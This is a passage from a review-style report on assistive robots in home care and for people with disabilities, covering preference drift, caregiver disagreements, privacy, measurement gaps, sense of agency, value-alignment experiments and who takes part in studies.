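The same laboratory uses slightly bolder inferences in other homes. Downs, in *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care*, describes a robot that takes standing at the microwave for more than a set number of seconds as a sign of confusion. It drives over and plays a video on how to use the microwave. The rule would also apply to someone waiting for food to heat, but an unwanted video does little harm. Sanborn (2025) reports in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home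 Testing* that the laboratory's pilots involve five families for about six months each. The researchers adapt the system to each household by hand. One robot suggests a walk when the temperature passes 65 degrees Fahrenheit, and another household needed an alert for when a man recovering from a hip fracture tries to get out of bed at night.

### Preferences that go out of date

One man in these pilots wanted a daily reminder to put on the right shoes for his walk. He later found it intrusive because he knew he could manage without it. A robot that kept following his original request would have continued to annoy him.

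PARAssist forgets everything older than seven days, so it can adapt if a user's back gets better, but it could also forget that they need help with a monthly job. CarryOn keeps a preference until the user revises it. It also remembers where things are and replaces that record when the camera shows something different. In one test, the researchers swapped hidden ingredients after the robot had memorised their places, and 9 of 12 planned steps were correct. In a simulation where objects had moved, the program fully corrected its memory in 153 of 176 cases.

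A robot can more easily detect that a carrot has moved than that its user has changed. The occupational therapists in the April 2026 study pointed out that the rules would not reduce the robot's announcements as a user grew comfortable with it, unless the user asked. Hu and colleagues recommend that people be able to inspect, correct and delete what a robot has stored about them. This would help most users, but someone with dementia may not remember that a setting exists. It would probably suit them better if the robot occasionally asked whether they still wanted a reminder.

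### When caregivers and residents disagree

Two people who share a robot can want different things from it. CarryOn gives each person a separate profile. When it held the profiles of two users with different habits, 16 of 18 steps in packing a bag for one of them were correct. Separate profiles prevent one person's habits from affecting the other's bag, but they don't help when both people care about the same action, as when the man with the hip fracture wants to get up at night and his family wants him not to fall.

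The New Hampshire team has people settle such matters among themselves. Jing Wang, the nursing researcher who studies the project's ethics, told Sanborn that researchers and participants decide together whether a household uses the robot at all and, if so, which jobs it does and how. An alert also accommodates both sides better than a robot that blocks the way, because the family can come and help the man up. But shared decisions work best while everyone can still take part in them. As dementia progresses, the caregiver's wishes are likely to count for more, partly because the caregiver can still change the program. Downs measured the robot's success by goals that the care team had set, such as taking medicine and using the coffee machine alone. Caregivers found it rewarding to see those goals met, but a resident who would rather have someone make the coffee could see the same result as a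 loss.

### The cost to privacy

A robot that learns by watching has to watch a lot. PARAssist interprets a camera image every 2.5 seconds and keeps a history of the user's activities for a week. A small model on a local computer does most of this processing, but selected images go to a large commercial model. The glasses in the EgoAsk study sent first-person video to the researchers' server, and one participant asked that the system process everything locally and upload nothing to a company.

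Collecting less data about users makes a robot's help worse, at least for unclear requests. When Aliasghari and Nejat removed the user's history from PARAssist, its first suggestion did nothing to start the washing machine in 4 of the 10 reaching runs. Families in the New Hampshire pilots who dislike cameras may be able to use wearable devices instead, which the team is exploring. Motion and door sensors already let the robot detect that someone has entered the bathroom without showing what they do there, which is enough for it to remind them to wash. People can also state preferences in their own words without being constantly observed, but a robot that relied only on those preferences would not notice when someone started to struggle with a task they had always done themselves.

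## How far alignment with user intent has been studied

Most experiments with assistive robots last less than an hour, but a user's growing difficulties take months to appear, so a robot that overlooks them could still do well in an experiment. To judge how well researchers have studied whether these robots match their users' wishes, we need to know what was measured, for how long and with whom.

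### What the literature counts show

Hagenow and colleagues reviewed research on shared control, including 49 papers on assistive robots. They searched the three general robotics venues with the highest citation scores: the journals *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* and *Science Robotics*, and the ICRA conference. They found 405 robot papers from 2020 to 2024 that used the term "shared autonomy" or "shared control", and dropped 210, including surveys and papers that mentioned shared control only as related or future work. Of the remaining 195, all but two came from ICRA and *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*.

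Of the 195 papers, 22 (11%) used intent or goal inference. A paper could belong to several categories, and the published totals don't show how many of those 22 were among the 49 assistive papers. Hagenow and colleagues covered only three venues, so their counts miss a lot of relevant work in assistive robotics. They left out specialist journals and the main conference on human-robot interaction, and their search terms would miss a feeding robot whose designers never called it shared control.

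Forty-one of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants, usually because the researchers ran no user study or only demonstrated the system themselves. The rest had a median of 10 participants. When 10 people choose between two robots, a simple statistical test finds a significant preference only if at least nine choose the same one. The test could not distinguish a robot that suits seven people and annoys three from one that makes no difference, and researchers could learn little from the study about why the three disliked it.

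Researchers also used different measures. The most common was the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. Others included success rate, completion time and effort, and many papers invented measures for their own task. Few benchmarks exist for shared control, so it is hard to tell whether one lab's robot fits its users better than another's.

### What each measure can miss

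| Measure | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the predicted goal | The robot knew which outcome the user wanted | Whether the user liked how the robot reached it |
| Time and effort | The task became quicker or easier | Whether the user would rather have done something else |
| Workload ratings | The task felt less demanding | Whether the result was worth having |
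| Agreement between user and robot | They moved or chose alike | Which of them gave way |
| Felt control | The user felt that their actions caused the result | Whether the available options were the ones they wanted |
| Outcomes over weeks | The person got more of what they wanted | Which feature of the robot made the difference |

A robot can do well on the first three measures and badly on the last. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, and her robot makes coffee in 2 minutes but takes 10 minutes to make tea and often spills it. In the first week she asks for tea on five mornings and coffee on two, so a drink takes 7.7 minutes on average. Two months later she asks for coffee every morning. The average time has fallen to 2 minutes, she has fewer spills to deal with, and the robot identifies every request correctly, but she no longer gets the drink she prefers.

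Measuring agreement or felt control wouldn't reveal the problem either, since she asked for coffee and got it. Researchers would have to ask what she would drink if the robot made both drinks equally well. Hagenow and colleagues suggest that a robot might change its user's habits in this way, and say such effects are not well understood.

### Feeling in control when the robot is right

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling events through one's own actions. Researchers can ask people about it directly or measure it through an effect called intentional binding. In a typical test, a person presses a key, hears a tone shortly after and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they caused the tone themselves, so a shorter estimate suggests a stronger sense of agency.

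Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested how a robot's help affects users' sense of agency. Twenty-four people steered a Kinova arm towards objects by joystick. In one part of the study, the experimenters varied the robot's share of control, α, without telling participants its value. As α rose, participants performed better but their sense of agency fell.

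The robot already had the correct target object, so wrong guesses cannot explain why participants felt less in control. Participants also kept some control at every setting, because the arm moved only while they used the joystick, and the joystick set its speed. A robot can therefore make people feel less in control even when it has the right goal and they can stop it at any time.

Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could estimate part of this loss from the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement. Suppose the user on the example table pushes straight ahead from (1,2) while the robot heads for the tissues, 45 degrees to the right. The hand moves 22.5 degrees away from the user's push if they share control equally, and 45 degrees away if the robot has full control. The robot could calculate this angle continuously and reduce its help when it grew too large. But the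 angle would also fall to zero if the user gave up and pushed the way the robot was going, so a small angle doesn't prove that the robot is doing what the user wants.

Longer use does not necessarily make people happier to give up control. Collier and colleagues cite a study in which people with spinal cord injuries compared manual control with full autonomy over three weeks. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but at the end participants were, on average, more satisfied with manual control.

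### Autonomy and agency are different things

The woman who gives up tea may have a strong sense of agency, because the robot does what she asks, but she has less autonomy if her choices no longer reflect what she values. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of both. The February 2026 revision covers 22 studies, published between 2011 and early 2024 and selected from 728 search results.

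Eight of the studies defined autonomy as a psychological need to act willingly and in line with one's values. Six defined the sense of agency as a feeling of control over actions and their consequences. Four used other definitions, such as the ability to make decisions with support from others, and four gave no definition. Five of the agency studies used intentional binding, while most of the others used questionnaires. Only two studies used the same questionnaire. None examined how autonomy and agency are related, so it is still unclear whether people need to feel in control of their actions to feel that those actions reflect their values.

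Glawe and colleagues found no consistent effect of robots on people's sense of agency or autonomy. In two experiments, people had a weaker sense of agency when they did a task with a robot than when they did it alone. In another, people had a stronger sense of agency when they watched a robotic hand make a movement like their own. People who had worked alongside industrial robots reported more autonomy when the robot helped as needed than when it helped all the time or not at all.

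In a study of delivery robots in the street, people's sense of agency rose when the robot showed its own planned path, but fell when it showed the path it predicted they would take, because they felt pressure to follow it. An assistive robot that displays a guess such as "you want the cup" might have a similar effect on some users, although in the studies of assistive arms, people steered better when they could see the robot's guess. Showing what the robot is about to do may be safer than showing what it predicts the person will do.

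The review by Glawe and colleagues offers little evidence about most of the machines in this report. It excluded robots that need a human operator or attach to the body, which rules out most shared-control arms, exoskeletons and prostheses. It did include one assistive arm, whose disabled and older users reported feeling autonomous, but the researchers who tested it did not define the term. Most of the 22 studies measured reactions to a robot or a single task. Only two sets of interviews, both about companion or pet robots, covered longer-term effects on people's lives, including the worry that too much assistance could make someone more dependent.

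### Changing the robot's values on purpose

Most research on value alignment assumes that people benefit when a robot adopts their values. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption in two experiments, with 30 and 24 university students. Participants played a soldier searching 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, a robot advised them whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. Sending it took about 15 seconds, while meeting a gunman without it meant losing 5 points of health.

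The right choice depends on how much a person values health compared with time. The robot scored each option as

reward = −(weight on health × health lost) − (weight on time × time lost)

The two weights add up to one. Participants completed three missions, each with a different version of the robot. One version used fixed weights. Another learned the participant's weights from their choices and used those weights to predict the participant's actions, but based its advice on its own weights. The third learned the participant's weights and adopted them as its own. The order of the versions varied.

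In the first experiment, the robot began with a good estimate of the participants' values, based on earlier data from similar people. In the second, it began by treating every possible weight as equally likely. The table compares the robot that kept fixed values with the one that adopted the participant's values.

| Average result | Good estimate, fixed values | Good estimate, adopted values | No estimate, fixed values | No estimate, adopted values |
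|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed (out of 40) | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Willingness to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 36.9 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

When the robot started with a good estimate of participants' values, the only significant difference was that participants were less willing to rely on the version that adopted their values (p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that its small adjustments made it harder to predict. Without that estimate, adopting participants' values significantly improved trust (p < 0.001), agreement and willingness to rely on the robot. Workload also differed significantly between the three versions. Learning participants' values without acting on them helped very little, with average trust of only 0.45.

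Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment, even though the score weighted remaining health and time by each participant's stated priorities. This is probably because participants saw the threat report themselves and could ignore bad advice. They made similar choices with every version, so agreement rose mainly because the robot's advice moved closer to what they would have done anyway. A robot arm that is already moving is harder for its user to ignore, so poor alignment could do more harm there.

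The first experiment also supports using sensible defaults. Participants trusted a robot with fixed values as much as one that adapted, because the fixed values already suited the group. But the participants were students in their early twenties at one university, and most people care more about a soldier's health than about a few seconds. A single default would probably suit far fewer people in a group with different impairments and routines.

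*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), by the same researchers, reports the 24-person experiment again, along with a simulation. When 70% of the sites contained a threat, simulated people who cared a lot about their health lost trust in a robot that took risks. When only 30% of the sites contained one, the mismatch affected trust much less. The simulated people followed a model of trust the researchers had chosen, so this is a prediction rather than evidence about real people.

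Trust could also be low when the person and the robot had the same values. If both were extremely cautious, the robot kept recommending the armoured vehicle, which usually wasted time because the site had no threat. The advice was reasonable given the risk, but the person judged it by the outcome. A feeding robot that always moves very slowly for safety could lose its user's trust in the same way.

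These experiments show that people can trust a robot more when it adopts their values. But the robot only gave advice during a simulated military mission and did not feed, lift or touch anyone. Participants chose between two actions, weighing two competing aims.

### Who takes part

Participants in these studies often don't have the impairments the robot is meant for. Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2023), in *Physically Assistive Robots*, reviewed 87 papers on robots that help disabled or older people by moving themselves or handling objects. They included only papers with a user study and left out rehabilitation. Half the papers had no participants with disabilities. The review of orthoses described earlier found a similar gap.

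In the reviewed papers, disabled people were much more likely to take part at the start of a project than at the end. Fourteen papers included early research to guide a design, and nearly all of these involved disabled people. But most evaluations of finished systems included only people without disabilities. Some researchers imitated impairments with blindfolds or braces, or had participants fall on purpose. Several described their tests as preliminary, but the reviewers found only a few follow-up studies with disabled participants.

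Having volunteers wear a blindfold or brace to simulate a disability can help test whether a robot works mechanically, but it can't reproduce years of practice with a wheelchair joystick or pain that gets worse during the afternoon. These volunteers can also eat normally after the experiment, so they may value a feeding robot differently from someone who would otherwise have to wait for a caregiver.

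In their review, Nanavati and colleagues compared the help people need with the help robots provide. They found that researchers had worked a lot on moving around, eating and housework, but relatively little on dressing, washing and managing medicines, which many people need help with. A robot can infer its user's goal perfectly and still be of little use if it can't do the task they most want help with.

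The shortage of disabled participants has practical causes. Nanavati, Srinivasa and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*, mention small samples and difficulties with recruitment and transport, all made worse by wider barriers disabled people face. Remote studies can help. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* reports that remote operation allowed a comparatively large number of people with profound motor impairments to take part, whereas many earlier studies had only one or a few.

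In human-robot interaction research more generally, readers often cannot tell whether disabled people took part. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), a review of diversity in the field, found that only 150 studies, or 18.1%, reported anything about participants' disability status. Thirteen deliberately excluded people with certain disabilities or forms of neurodivergence. That may be reasonable in a study of factory robots, but it leaves designers of home robots with little evidence about many potential users.

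### What people with spinal cord injuries expect

In *Exploring Barriers and Enablers for the Intention to Use Assistive Robotics*, Frennert, Persson and colleagues (2026) asked whether people would want to use a robot, whereas most experiments begin after someone has agreed to use one. They held interviews and workshops in Sweden and Spain with 39 people with spinal cord injuries in the neck, 12 relatives and 26 professionals who work with such patients. The discussions covered assistive robots in general, and particularly extra robotic arms and fingers that a person could wear.

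Many of the people with injuries wanted to be more independent, especially in washing, dressing, eating and drinking. But they doubted that a robot would help enough to be worth the trouble. One had tried a robotic arm in hospital and found it too large and complicated for daily use. Almost all worried that they lacked the technical skill to operate a robot, and many feared that a visible robotic limb would make them look strange. All three groups worried about cost, even in Sweden, where the state subsidises some equipment.

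Relatives and professionals worried more about reliability and safety than the users did. One professional imagined a feeding robot that switches off and "leaves you halfway with the fork in your mouth". Relatives also doubted that a robot would reduce their work. One thought that whoever set up the arm "would end up assisting him more than the robotic arm". For this family, a robot might not be worth having if someone had to strap it on each morning, even if it inferred every goal correctly.

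Participants also described pain, fatigue and abilities that changed during the day and over the years, which made them reluctant to put energy into learning to use new equipment. These changes are also a problem for a robot that learns preferences, because a setting that suits someone in the morning may be wrong by evening.

Participants believed that a robot could give them more independence if it met all their requirements, but doubted that it would, which Frennert and colleagues call a "meaningfulness paradox". None of them had used a wearable robotic limb, so the study shows their expectations rather than their reactions to using one. Those expectations still matter because a robot can't learn the preferences of someone who never accepts it.

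### An old subject with short experiments

Assistive robotics has arguably studied alignment for decades under other names, so a search for only the phrase "value alignment" would miss nearly all of this work. In the 1970s, engineers were building shared-control systems that inferred an operator's task. Four years before Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out the theory of value alignment as a game between a person and a robot, Dragan and Srinivasa measured how much help people wanted. Rehabilitation researchers have long worked on detecting how a patient is trying to move and giving only the help they lack.

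In their review of intent inference, Hoffman and colleagues conclude that researchers have studied limited domains, made unrealistic simplifications about people's intentions and mostly made short-term predictions of what people will do. They also point out that "intention" can mean a strategy, a choice of object or a preference, so two papers on inferring intention may have little in common.

Hoffman and colleagues' review cannot settle the matter alone, because it covered mainly three years of research and left out exoskeletons and most work on learning preferences, where some of the best evidence for the first view lies. Researchers have also begun to look beyond a user's next movement. The feeding robots tested at home let people change how they received help over several days, and the dementia pilots in New Hampshire last about six months per family. But the feeding trials involved only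 a few people, and the dementia robots infer little about what their users want.

Researchers have therefore long built robots that try to follow people's intentions, but they have much less evidence that people end up living more as they wish. The second view describes more accurately what has been tested. Better goal prediction is still valuable, since a robot shouldn't hand a cup to someone who wants a tissue. But prediction accuracy doesn't measure whether someone has given up tea, lost confidence in doing things alone or stopped using the robot.

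Researchers could find this out by running longer trials, without much new technology. Frennert and colleagues recommend that people try a robot under supervision, use it at home for a while and then decide with their relatives and clinicians whether it is useful. Researchers could ask each person at the start what they want to do more often, and check at the end whether they do. They could also record which requests people have stopped making and ask why, since a person may stop asking for tea because they no longer want it or because they no longer expect it to be good.
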